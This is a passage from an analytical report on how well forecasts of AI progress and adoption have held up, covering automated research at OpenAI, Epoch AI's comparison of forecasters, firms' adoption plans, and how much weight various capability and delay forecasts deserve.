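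Forecasters at the laboratories have done better so far on the automation of research. When Clark wrote in May 2026, OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September, and it announced one in September. However, OpenAI assessed the result itself, and its agents still needed frequent help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. It concludes that frontier companies are close to handing the execution of research over to AI entirely. Clark's forecast also depends on AI choosing what to research, which is a separate step.

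Good short-term forecasts do not show whose long-term dates are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well, and the small advantage of those who expected it later was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about whether better scores will greatly affect society.

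There is much less evidence about the accuracy of adoption forecasts. In the Federal Reserve's data, American firms' adoption plans were accurate the first time and slightly too fast the second. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew far faster in early 2026 than the company had planned. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected productivity gains that most of them had not yet seen, which looks optimistic, but their three-year forecast period is not over. The forecasts that have come due so far barely test the common belief that technologists overestimate the speed of adoption, though it may be right.

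For the capability delay, Lifland's conditional odds deserve more weight than the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute dates, which have been too late in the past and do not measure a delay. Lifland's odds still deserve only limited weight, because they are one person's judgement about something that has never happened. Many informed people in the broad surveys expect progress to stall somewhere, which is a good reason to keep a long tail in the estimate. None of these surveys covers how long laboratories will hold back a finished system. Barnett's allowance for regulation comes closest to a forecast of the release delay, but it was a guess made before any of the 2026 incidents.

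Firms' own plans are the best guide to adoption over the next six months, and LEAP's forecast of 18% of working hours is a reasonable check on a model's estimate for 2030. Surveys and forecasts offer almost no evidence on the proficiency delay. The Anthropic staff who expect AI to do 80% of their work by 2030 know their jobs well, but the remaining 20% could be the senior-level work.
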